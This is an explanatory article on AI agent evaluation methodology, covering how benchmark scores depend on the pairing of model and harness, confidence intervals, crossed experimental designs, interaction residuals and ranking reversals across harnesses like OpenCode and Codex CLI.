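# How AI agent evaluation results depend on the model and the harness, and how to test whether a finding holds for each model

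## What an agent benchmark score measures

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps. It reads the state of its environment, takes an action, observes the result and takes the next action. Most current agents use a large language model, which generates text in response to text. The model cannot open a file or run a command by itself, so a second piece of software, the harness (many papers call it a "scaffold"), executes actions. The harness also composes the text that the model receives. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are models, and Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode are harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines this type of agent as a model coupled with a harness.

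A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. A model needs a harness to attempt an agent task, so a benchmark score measures a *pairing* of one model, at a given reasoning setting (how much it works through a problem before answering), with one harness. A *run* is one attempt by a pairing at one task.

### One run, step by step

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a typical coding task in which the agent must fix an application that lets users log in with an empty password field. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding harness, Codex CLI, in enough detail to trace how such a task would run in it.

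The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, tool definitions (including one for a tool that runs shell commands), a description of what the sandbox permits, the current working directory and, last, the request to fix the login. The model then generates either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it might request the command that prints the login code. This request is only text, so nothing happens outside the model until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the tool call and its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next response may request an edit, and the one after that a test. If the test fails, the error message becomes part of the next prompt.

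The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as a report that the login is fixed. The prompt grows with every step, and each model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex CLI replaces the history with a shorter version when the history passes a length threshold. Evaluators usually also limit steps, time or cost.

A grader then scores the state of the environment at the end of the run, not the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports a flight as booked succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. For the login task, the grader runs tests that submit an empty and a null password to the edited code. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Graders can be wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues,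 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after an audit of 138 problems found material faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of them.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a harness into six functions. The right-hand column below illustrates each with the login task.

| Function | What the harness does | In the login task |
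|---|---|---|
| Observe | Converts raw feedback into something the model can use | Cuts a long test log down to the errors |
| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | Keeps or drops the login code that the model read ten steps ago |
| Control | Coordinates generation, retries, recovery, delegation and stopping | Queries the model again after a malformed tool call |
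| Act | Maps the model's proposals to operations | Turns a proposed edit into a changed file |
| Update | Stores memory and files between steps | Saves a summary of what the tests showed |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets, checks and the handover to the grader | Blocks network access; submits the final patch |

In their notation the model's proposal at step *t* is *y*ₜ ~ *M*(· | *c*ₜ): a random draw from the model *M*, given the context *c*ₜ. The harness builds *c*ₜ from the goal, the observations so far and its stored memory, and the harness also determines which action, if any, follows from *y*ₜ. Two harnesses can therefore present the same model with different text at every step and do different things with identical replies. The environment and the criteria for success lie outside the harness, which is why researchers can hold both fixed while they exchange one harness for another.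 (Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that launches runs and collects grades; "harness" alone here always means the agent's.)

A run can also finish properly and achieve little. Zhang and colleagues count a run as validly completed if it terminates normally and leaves something the grader can process. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office-style workflows, the model Kimi K2.7 validly completed 100% of its runs in the Codex CLI harness but scored 11.96 out of 100. In the DeepAgents harness, it validly completed only 53.25% of its runs but scored 58.65.

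### What a published score averages over

Two runs of the same model and harness on the same task may end differently because the model samples its text at random, so benchmarks average the scores of multiple runs. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 software tasks written by practising engineers, each of seven models attempted every task five times. Each run received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. A model's score on a task is the mean of its five runs, and its published score is the mean of its task scores, so every task has equal weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%.

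Models with similar mean scores can behave quite differently. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on at least one of five runs for 47 tasks, but on all five for only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. The first count matters to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and the second to someone who gets a single attempt.

A score also depends on which runs count. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran any run that hit the step or output limit, which affected 27 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered both scores.

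All of this took place in one harness, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran several models in each of four harnesses. The grid below shows success rates, in percent, for two of those harnesses on 45 repository repair tasks. Each cell covers 180 runs, four per task. The averages are simple means of the published cells.

| Model | OpenCode | Codex CLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2 | 36.1 | 34.2 |
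| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Average | 41.5 | 26.0 | 33.8 |

A leaderboard normally shows one column of such a grid, or one cell from each row, with the harness varying between rows. A paper that compares harnesses may show only the bottom row.

### Four claims a score may support

The claim that needs the least evidence is about a model and harness together, such as "MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solves about 63% of tasks like these." Supporting it requires enough tasks and runs, tasks that resemble the intended work, and the same versions and settings in use as in the test. It does not require separating the model's effect on the score from the harness's. Settings can change the score considerably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, relays a report by MiniMax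 that its model's score on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, differed by 23 percentage points between the company's own programming interface and a standard one.

To claim that one model is better than another, say that MiniMax M3 is better at repairing code than DeepSeek V4 Flash, evaluators need to show that the difference persists across the harnesses in which people would use the two models. In the grid it does not, since the order flips between the columns. Evaluators who can use only one harness have to compromise. DeepSWE gives every model the same single command-line tool, while ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model its provider's native tool interface. Zhang and colleagues point out that identical tools do not guarantee equal conditions, because one model may find an interface easy that another finds hard. With native tools, Vrdoljak and colleagues concede, it is unclear how much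 of a gap comes from tool design, and they decline to call their leaderboard a ranking of overall model quality. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products for assessing the most that current systems can do. It reports that switching only the harness changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

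A claim that one harness is better than another requires running the same models on the same tasks in both, and the advantage must appear in each model the claim covers. In the grid, OpenCode beats Codex CLI by roughly 16 points on average, but two of the four models did slightly better in Codex CLI. The results support the narrower claim that OpenCode is better for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 on these tasks.

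Finally, some people claim that a change helps agents in general, such as a memory tool, a new style of instruction or better documentation for a software library. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* tested changes of the last kind, with one run for each combination of model, revision and task. It compared several aids, including curated documentation and a copy of the library's source code, and a model sometimes did better with the source code. A claim about agents in general covers models that nobody tested, including some that do not exist yet. For the claim to be true, the change has to help across models and still help when the harness changes. For the experiment to support it, the models tested also have to resemble the ones left out. A higher mean score after the change doesn't show that either condition is met.

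### How precise a score is

A difference between scores can support one of these claims only if it is larger than chance would produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar tasks. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. If each task is attempted once and scored as pass or fail, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. At a 50% success rate on 100 tasks, that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that a model that answers 52 out of 100 questions correctly is not reliably better than one that answers 50.

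A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%. If researchers drew many samples of 100 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the success rate on the whole imaginary set. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks. The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, a large-sample approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many agent benchmarks are smaller than that, so their intervals are rough.

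Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a score only up to a point, because five runs on each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent observations. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs don't reduce that part. In Miller's example, the success rates of individual tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 tasks, running each task four times instead of once would lower the standard error from 5 points to about 3.5, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.9. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 95% intervals that reflect the choice of tasks were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, compared with ±0.4 to ±1.9 for intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. A leaderboard that reports only run-to-run intervals makes its ranking look more certain than it is.

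Most claims are about the difference between two scores, and the uncertainty of that difference depends on whether both pairings attempted the same tasks. Suppose pairing A solves 60 of 100 tasks and pairing B solves 50. If they attempted separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 7 points. The interval for A's ten-point lead then runs from roughly −4 to +24, so the lead could be due to chance.

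Now suppose that A and B attempted the same 100 tasks. Both solved 45, both failed 35, A alone solved 15, and B alone solved 5. The analyst can subtract the scores task by task and compute the standard error of these *paired differences*. Eighty of the differences are zero, so the standard error drops to about 4.4 points and the interval runs from roughly +1 to +19. The lead is still ten points, but the interval now excludes zero because tasks that are easy or hard for both pairings no longer add noise.

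Miller's general formula is

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · *r* · SE_A · SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of task scores. The gain depends on *r* being positive, which it usually is, since different models tend to find the same tasks hard. If *r* were zero, pairing would gain nothing. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, *r* was only 0.42. Treating their scores as independent would put an interval of about ±7.2 points around the 3.6-point lead of Claude Opus 5.5; the paired interval that Vrdoljak and colleagues report runs from −1.4 to +9.7. It is narrower, and it still includes zero.

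Other benchmarks are now designed for paired comparisons from the start. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversation with simulated users, gave all eleven agents the same 72 tasks. Task difficulty was the larger of the two sources of variation, and comparing agents on the same tasks removes it. Even then, the benchmark's main score separated only 17 of the 55 pairs of agents.

Wang finds that after pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty, most of the remaining noise typically comes from the randomness of individual runs. Repeating runs therefore helps more when comparing two scores than when measuring one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates the standard error of a difference at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with both pairing and averaging over many answers per problem.

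All of these intervals assume a fixed harness. The range from −1.4 to +9.7 describes how the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra might vary across similar tasks with the same harness and tools. A different harness could move the gap outside that range. Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet tested this by running the comparison in a single shared harness.

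## When a change of harness changes the ranking of models

To test whether a gap between two models persists across harnesses, researchers can run every model in every harness on the same tasks. This is called a *crossed design*. It fills every cell of a grid like the one above for the 45 repository repair tasks, so analysts can compare a harness's effect on one model with its effect on another.

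### Main effects and interactions

In that grid, MiniMax M3 scores 62.8% in OpenCode and 30.6% in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scores 32.2% in OpenCode and 36.1% in Codex CLI.

The *main effect* of a harness is the average difference it makes across the models in the experiment. The two models average 47.5% in OpenCode and 33.3% in Codex CLI, so the main effect of moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode is +14.2 points. Models have main effects too. MiniMax M3 scores an average of 12.5 points higher than DeepSeek across the two harnesses.

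MiniMax M3 gained 32.2 points from the move and DeepSeek lost 3.9, so neither gained the average of 14.2. An *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on another. Here it is the difference between the two changes, about 36 points. The gap between the models shifts by the same amount, from a 30.6-point lead for MiniMax M3 in OpenCode to a 5.6-point lead for DeepSeek in Codex CLI. Without an interaction, switching harnesses would shift both scores equally and leave the gap the same. Measured scores always show some interaction, if only because of chance.

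Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works differently in different groups of patients, and they distinguish two cases. In a *quantitative* interaction, only the size of the effect varies, so the same treatment is best for everyone. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps against early breast cancer with or without oestrogen receptors, but helps more when the cancer has them. In a *qualitative* interaction, the ranking reverses, so treatment A is better for some patients and treatment B for others. *Quint*, a paper on software for finding such groups, also uses the term "disordinal" for this case.

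The ranking of models can change with the harness, and the ranking of harnesses can change with the model. Both rankings reverse in the four cells above, but the models' ranking can reverse even when the harnesses' ranking doesn't. If DeepSeek had scored 31% in Codex CLI, OpenCode would have been the better harness for both models, but DeepSeek would still have led in one harness and trailed in the other. People choosing a model therefore have to check different comparisons from people choosing a harness.

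A reversal is also harder to establish than an interaction. Showing an interaction only requires that the gap between two models changed by more than chance would explain, while showing a reversal requires that the gap be distinguishable from zero in each harness, with opposite signs. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* notes that tests for a change in the size of an effect often miss real differences, and tests for a change in its direction miss even more. In the drug trial it discusses, one test gave weak evidence that the size of the effect differed between patients in the United States and patients elsewhere, and a second test found no evidence that the direction differed.

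### Ten models in seven harnesses

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of seven harnesses and ten models on 274 general office and engineering tasks. In one task, the agent has to collect two documents from each of six people, archive the latest valid versions, update a register and remind only those with something missing. A scoring program checks the resulting files and records. Each task consists of three to seven modules with fixed weights, and a module earns its weight only if all its checks pass. The task scores zero if the agent tampers with protected resources, discloses sensitive data or takes a prohibited action.

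Every pairing received the same task inputs and could take at most 150 turns. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools, context management and error recovery. Each pairing attempted each task once, for a total of 19,180 runs.

The table shows mean scores out of 100 for six of the ten models, with each model's best harness in bold. The bottom row shows the average over all ten models, and the harnesses are ordered by that average.

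| Model | OpenCode | Hermes | Codex | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Goose | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.2 | 69.8 | **73.1** | 71.6 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 | **69.5** | 68.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.5 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 66.3 | **69.9** | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.0 | 67.3 | **69.5** | 64.3 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
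| Kimi-K3 | **69.5** | 68.2 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | **59.6** | 58.9 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 57.2 |
| All ten models | 67.4 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 65.0 |

These six models have six different best harnesses. No harness is best for all ten models, and only Nanobot is best for none.

Most of these leads are small, though. Yao and colleagues print 95% intervals for only two differences between harnesses, and these extend about 3.5 points to either side. OpenCode never trails a model's best harness by more than 2.7 points, so it could be as good as any other harness for all ten models.

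Yao and colleagues also tested whether the preferences carry over to new tasks. They used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model and a single harness for all models, then compared the two policies on the remaining tasks. Choosing a harness for each model changed the mean score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Matching the harness to the model thus seems to help agents complete tasks fully, while the differences at the top of the mean-score table look mostly like noise.

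The reversals are larger further down the table. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.0 points higher in Claude Code than in Nanobot, while Kimi-K3 scored 5.2 points lower. Both differences are larger than 3.5 points.

The ranking of models also changes with the harness. Kimi-K3 ranks third of ten in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranks seventh in OpenCode and second in Claude Code. Kimi-K3 leads Luna by 2.6 points in OpenCode, and Luna leads Kimi-K3 by 9.5 points in Claude Code. If gaps between models are about as uncertain as gaps between harnesses, only Luna's lead is clear. The 12-point change in the gap between the two models is good evidence of an interaction between model and harness, but it does not establish that their true order reverses.

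The reversal between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K3 is better supported. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads by 4.8 points in Claude Code and trails by 4.3 in Nanobot, and both gaps exceed the rough margin. This reversal could still be due to chance. Ten models and seven harnesses give 945 combinations of two models and two harnesses, and anyone who searches all of them will find some reversals by chance.

On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other non-text material, the swings are much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi-K3 by 41 points in Codex and trails by 12 in OpenClaw. With so few tasks, the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

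### The interaction residual

Kimi-K3's score in Claude Code looks low, but the raw score alone does not show how unusual it is. Perhaps Kimi-K3 is a weak model, or Claude Code a weak harness. The *interaction residual* takes both into account:

interaction residual = pairing's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

The calculation compares the observed score with an *additive* prediction, in which each model and each harness contributes a fixed amount. Kimi-K3 averages 66.0 over the seven harnesses, about one point above the overall average of 65.0. Claude Code averages 65.9 over the ten models, also about one point above. The additive prediction is therefore roughly 67. (The formula adds the overall average back because both of the other averages already include it.) The actual score was 60.0:

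60.0 − 66.0 − 65.9 + 65.0 = −6.9

Yao and colleagues report −6.95 without rounding, so Kimi-K3 in Claude Code scored about seven points lower than expected from the two averages.

A residual measures how far a score is from its predicted value, so choosing a harness by its residual could mean choosing the worst one available. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 66.5 with Nanobot, its lowest score with any of the seven harnesses. The residual is still about +0.6, because Nanobot's average is so low that the predicted score was slightly lower.

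Residuals also depend on which other models are in the experiment. Removing Qwen3.8-27B, which scored only 25.9 in Goose, changes the residual of Kimi-K3 in Claude Code from −6.95 to −6.06, and that of GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose from +4.62 to +1.92. GLM-5.3-Flash's score in Goose is still 69.9, but its residual falls because Goose's average rises by four points without Qwen, from 62.5 to 66.5, while the overall average rises by only 1.4. More than half of what looked like an unusually good fit between GLM-5.3-Flash and Goose therefore came from Qwen's poor results. Removing Qwen also changes the residual of GPT-5.6 Sol in Nanobot from slightly positive to slightly negative.

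The residuals in each row and each column add up to zero, so a model cannot do better than predicted in every harness, and one extreme cell pushes the other residuals in its row and column in the opposite direction. Residuals are therefore most useful for finding pairings to examine more closely. Unlike a residual, a comparison of two raw scores, such as Kimi-K3 in Claude Code and in OpenCode, does not change when another model is added to or removed from the experiment.

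### Four harnesses on six benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested fewer pairings of model and harness than Harness-Bench, but they used more varied benchmarks and ran each task four times instead of once. They paired each of four harnesses (DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI) with each of four models. The six benchmarks cover code repair, command-line work, simulated customer service, planning over very long contexts, office work spread over several days, and selecting written "skills" from a large pool. Two of them have results for only three models, because DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview cannot handle the images and other media they require.

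A shared adapter started the tasks and gave all harnesses the same tool permissions, resource budgets and termination conditions. The harnesses otherwise ran as their developers designed them, with minor changes so they could work unattended. The experiment therefore compares complete harnesses, each with its own prompts, tools and recovery rules.

The code repair tasks, SWE-bench-45, are the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators expected to take an experienced developer at least an hour. Nearly half of them come from a single project, the web framework Django. Success rates, in percent, for all four harnesses were:

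| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax M3 ranks above DeepSeek in OpenCode and below it in Codex CLI, and the two tie in DeepAgents. DeepSeek would rank first of the four models on a leaderboard that used only Codex CLI, but third on one that used only OpenCode.

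Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these gaps, but the standard error formula from the previous section gives a rough upper limit on the margins if we treat the data as if each pairing attempted each task only once and the two models attempted separate sets of tasks. Both assumptions should make the margins too wide. Even so, MiniMax M3's 30.6-point lead in OpenCode exceeds its margin of about ±20 points, while DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead in Codex CLI is well inside its margin of about ±19. The true margin for DeepSeek's lead is probably narrower, but Zhang and colleagues found that a five-point gap between two other pairings on the same 45 tasks was compatible with zero. The results therefore show clearly that MiniMax M3's advantage disappears in Codex CLI, but not that DeepSeek is better there.

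In the same table, the reversal between Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is better supported than the one between DeepSeek and MiniMax M3. Kimi leads by 26.7 points in OpenCode, with a pessimistic margin of ±19. It trails by 16.1 points in Codex CLI, barely more than its margin of just under ±16.

LOCA-Bench tests planning over long contexts with 75 tasks. Codex CLI is the best harness for all four models, by at least 15 points, so the interaction is quantitative for the choice of harness. The ranking of models, however, depends on the harness. MiniMax M3 comes first in Codex CLI, with 87.0%, and last in Pi CLI, with 12.7%. It leads Kimi K2.7 by 33 points in Codex CLI and trails it by 22 in Pi CLI, and both gaps are well outside the pessimistic margins of about ±13 to ±14 points.

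If a reversal depended only on the two models and the two harnesses, it should look similar on other tasks. DeepSeek and MiniMax M3 both ran on four benchmarks, which makes it possible to check this. The last two columns give DeepSeek's lead over MiniMax M3 in percentage points, and a minus sign means MiniMax M3 is ahead.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lead in OpenCode | Lead in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
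| SWE-bench-45 (code repair) | 45 | −30.6 | +5.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 89 | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| VitaBench (simulated services) | 400 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| LOCA-Bench (long contexts) | 75 | +10.0 | −36.3 |

On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 leads in Codex CLI and DeepSeek leads in OpenCode, the opposite of the pattern on SWE-bench-45. On Terminal-Bench 2, the ranking is the same in both harnesses. VitaBench shows the same reversal as SWE-bench-45, with much smaller gaps but almost nine times as many tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an interval of about ±3.4 points for a different comparison on VitaBench. Intervals of that width around the VitaBench gaps would just exclude zero in both harnesses, so the smaller reversal on VitaBench is better supported than the larger one on SWE-bench-45.

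The interaction between model and harness therefore also depends on the task, which averaging over benchmarks can hide. Zhang and colleagues computed interaction residuals for the rate of valid completion rather than for task scores. Kimi K2.7's rate in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the additive prediction on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. Its residual averaged +0.1 over all six benchmarks, which would suggest no interaction.

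Changing the conditions within a single benchmark can reverse which harness scores higher for a model. In AgentSkillOS, the agent has to find useful skills in a pool and then produce a set of files. With 200 skills in the pool, MiniMax M3 scored 93.5 in OpenCode and 85.4 in Pi CLI. With 900 skills and the same 30 tasks, it scored 64.1 in OpenCode and 90.0 in Pi CLI. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), another crossed experiment with four harnesses, five models and three benchmarks, explicitly raises the question of which advantages persist when the task changes.

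### What a reversal says about the models

A single well-supported reversal is enough to refute the claim that one model beats another on a set of tasks whatever the harness. Reversals also affect which model a team should choose. A team that uses Pi CLI for long-context tasks like those in LOCA-Bench would choose badly if it relied on a leaderboard made with Codex CLI, where MiniMax M3 comes first.

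One model may still be more capable than the other even if their ranking changes with the harness. MiniMax M3 solved about 31% of the SWE-bench-45 tasks in Codex CLI and twice that share in OpenCode, so the lower score cannot be the limit of what the model can do. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the tasks. A high score is better evidence of ability, though the harness may have supplied part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues allow that an interface may keep a model from using abilities it has, and that a harness with a lot of support for a particular kind of task may do some of the work itself.

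One way to compare models whose ranking changes with the harness is to use each model's best score across harnesses. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 then leads DeepSeek by 62.8 to 36.1. This comparison is sensible for someone who can use any of the four harnesses, but it is a weaker measure of the models themselves. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high because chance helped to select it, and the result covers only the harnesses tried. DeepSeek's four scores lie within five points of each other, which could mean that the model is near its limit on these tasks or that none of the four harnesses suits it well.

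Averaging each model's scores over the harnesses avoids selecting lucky scores, but the ranking then depends on the mix of harnesses. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 leads DeepSeek by 12.5 points when the average covers OpenCode and Codex CLI, but DeepSeek leads by 2.8 points when it covers DeepAgents and Codex CLI. Neither pair is the right one for judging the models in general. An average is informative about a particular use if its weights match how often people will use each harness.

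When changing the whole harness reverses a ranking, the cause is also unknown, because prompts, tools, context management and stopping rules all change at once. The reversal applies only to the versions tested. Yao and colleagues ran OpenCode 1.18.8 and Zhang and colleagues ran 1.15.6, and the two experiments used different generations of the Kimi and Qwen models. Neither experiment can therefore confirm or refute a specific reversal found in the other.

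## Why a harness suits one model and not another

A crossed design can show that a harness helps one model more than another, but not which part of the harness makes the difference. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one component and keep the rest fixed. More often, they read the logs of finished runs and look for a problem that occurs in the low-scoring pairing but not in the others. Logs show how often the problem occurred, but not whether it lowered the score, since it may be a symptom of some other failure or may have had very little effect on the agent.

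Small gaps in score may be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that most experiments comparing harnesses run each pairing of model and harness only once. When researchers ran the same pairing on SWE-bench Verified ten times without changing anything, its scores differed by up to 6 points.

### Tools and action formats

A harness can execute an action only if it can parse one from the model's reply. Harnesses differ in the tools they provide, the format they require for tool calls, and how they handle replies that don't fit that format. The same model therefore has to meet different requirements in OpenCode, Codex CLI and the other harnesses.

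Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, the benchmark of office work spread over several days, look like a clear mismatch between model and harness. Each row below covers 400 runs, four for each of 100 tasks.

| Harness | Mean score | Valid completion (%) | Runs with a planned action that the model never issued (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0 | 0 |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100.0 | 6.8 |
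| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99.3 | 40.5 |

In Codex CLI and Pi CLI, nearly every run ended normally and produced output that could be graded, but the agent had done little of the work. Both harnesses can support these tasks, since MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between 52 and 63 using the same harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Kimi was planning actions without issuing them. They used a script to find responses that had a planned action in the reasoning but no tool call or visible text. The last column of the table shows the share of runs with at least one such response. These responses occurred only in the two harnesses where Kimi scored about 12, and all but one were the last response in the run.

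However, these missing actions do not explain the low scores. In each of the two harnesses, affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below unaffected ones. If every affected run in Pi CLI had scored 1.3 points more, the average over all 400 runs would have risen by about half a point (0.405 × 1.3), while the gap to OpenCode is 58 points. In Codex CLI, 93% of runs were unaffected and still scored about 12.

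The harnesses' recovery rules do not easily explain the scores either. OpenCode scored highest with no external fallback, whereas Codex CLI queries the model again after a malformed action and DeepAgents adds a final pass.

The failure appears systematic, because taking the best of four runs on each task raises Kimi's average from 70.4 to 81.8 in OpenCode but only from 11.9 to 12.1 in Pi CLI. Kimi also used few tokens in the two low-scoring harnesses. Both results are consistent with runs that end before Kimi has done much work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that results in Pi CLI and Codex CLI depend on how consistently a model follows the expected action format. Testing this would require changing only the format.

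On LOCA-Bench, the long-context planning benchmark, Kimi validly completed 98% of its runs in Codex CLI and scored higher than in any other harness. On SWE-bench-45, the set of 45 long code repairs, it validly completed only 39% of its runs in Codex CLI and often left no patch that the grader could apply. A general inability to use Codex CLI's format therefore cannot fully explain the SWE-bench-45 failures.

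Yao and colleagues found a more specific mismatch between Qwen3.8-27B and Goose. Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode. OpenCode has a `read` tool for opening files. Goose has a tool for opening images, `read_image`, but none for text files, so agents have to read those through the shell. In the 261 Qwen runs that Yao and colleagues inspected in each harness, Qwen called nonexistent tools 69 times in Goose and never in OpenCode, and 68 of those calls were for `read` or `read_file`. A separate check found 273 attempts to open text files with `read_image`.

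In one task, the agent had to recover a set of calibration certificates. At its tenth request, Qwen identified two mistakes, choosing the image tool and using an incomplete filename, but it repeated both in its next calls. It eventually read the file and queried the database but never wrote the recovery plan, and six required files were missing. In OpenCode, the same model read the file at its third request, wrote the plan by its eighth and scored 0.92 out of 1.

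Yao and colleagues picked this example from tasks on which Qwen scored zero in Goose and at least 0.80 in OpenCode, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Qwen called missing tools on only 33 tasks. Even if those calls had turned a perfect score into a zero on all 33, they would have lowered its average over 261 runs by about 13 points, a third of the 39-point gap. Image-reader errors affected 153 tasks, but other models made similar errors and lost far less. The table shows how often six models used the wrong type of tool in a sample of 80 Goose runs each. The samples contain different tasks, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

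| Model | Wrong-tool errors in Goose | Score in Goose | Score in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 25.9 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 52.7 | 59.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made almost as many of these errors as Qwen and scored only three points lower in Goose than in OpenCode. Qwen recovered from 40 of the 41 tool errors of all kinds in its sample, but making a valid call did not always lead to further progress. Half of its runs in Goose ended after five requests or fewer, compared with a median of 15 in OpenCode. The logs show that the tool calls Qwen tends to make do not match Goose's tools, but they do not show how much of the gap would disappear after adding only a `read` tool to Goose.

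Gemma-4-31B made no wrong-tool errors in the sample, so its lower score in Goose seems to have a different cause. On 71 tasks that require recovering from errors or interruptions, it scored 16.0 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, compared with 3.3 points lower on the remaining tasks. Differences in the type of work explain only part of this contrast. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 3.8 points higher in Goose than in OpenCode on the recovery tasks. The harness therefore seems to affect Gemma's score most when something has gone wrong, though the recovery tasks may also differ from the others in ways that the labels do not capture.

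### Context management

A harness also needs a rule for what to keep when the history becomes too long. It can drop the oldest turns, shorten old tool results or replace the history with a summary. *When the harness decides success* (2026) sets out to test the hypothesis that dropping old turns lowers success only when the agent cannot observe the lost information again. For example, an agent can reopen a file by taking an extra step, but it cannot recover a message that the environment shows only once.

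The same rule can affect models differently because they differ in how much text they can take in at once and how quickly they fill that space. In Claude Code, an average Harness-Bench task added about 48,000 tokens of new text to the history with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 14,500 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) came closer than the log studies to isolating the effect of context management. Lewis ran the same model on the same coding tasks with two versions of a harness. The control version sent the model the full conversation in order. The other kept the same record but shortened tool results as they aged, once the context began to fill up. New results still entered at full length.

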